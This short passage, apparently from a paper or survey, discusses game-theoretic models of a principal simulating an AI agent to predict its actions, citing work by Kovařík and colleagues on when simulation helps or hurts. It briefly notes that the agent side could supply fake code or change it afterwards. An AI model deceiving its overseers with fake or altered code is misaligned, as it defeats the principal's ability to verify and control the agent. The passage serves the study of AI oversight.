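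The simulation and off-switch models assume that both sides know the game. A principal that doesn't know the agent's payoffs can't tell whether it is in the trust game, where simulation helps, or the commitment game, where it hurts. Kovařík and colleagues show that the equilibria of a typical game are easy to compute if the principal knows the payoffs and simulation takes few resources and reveals the agent's exact action. The principal can then check whether simulation would help before it starts simulating. It also has to be sure that it is simulating the right agent, since the other side could supply fake code or change the code afterwards.
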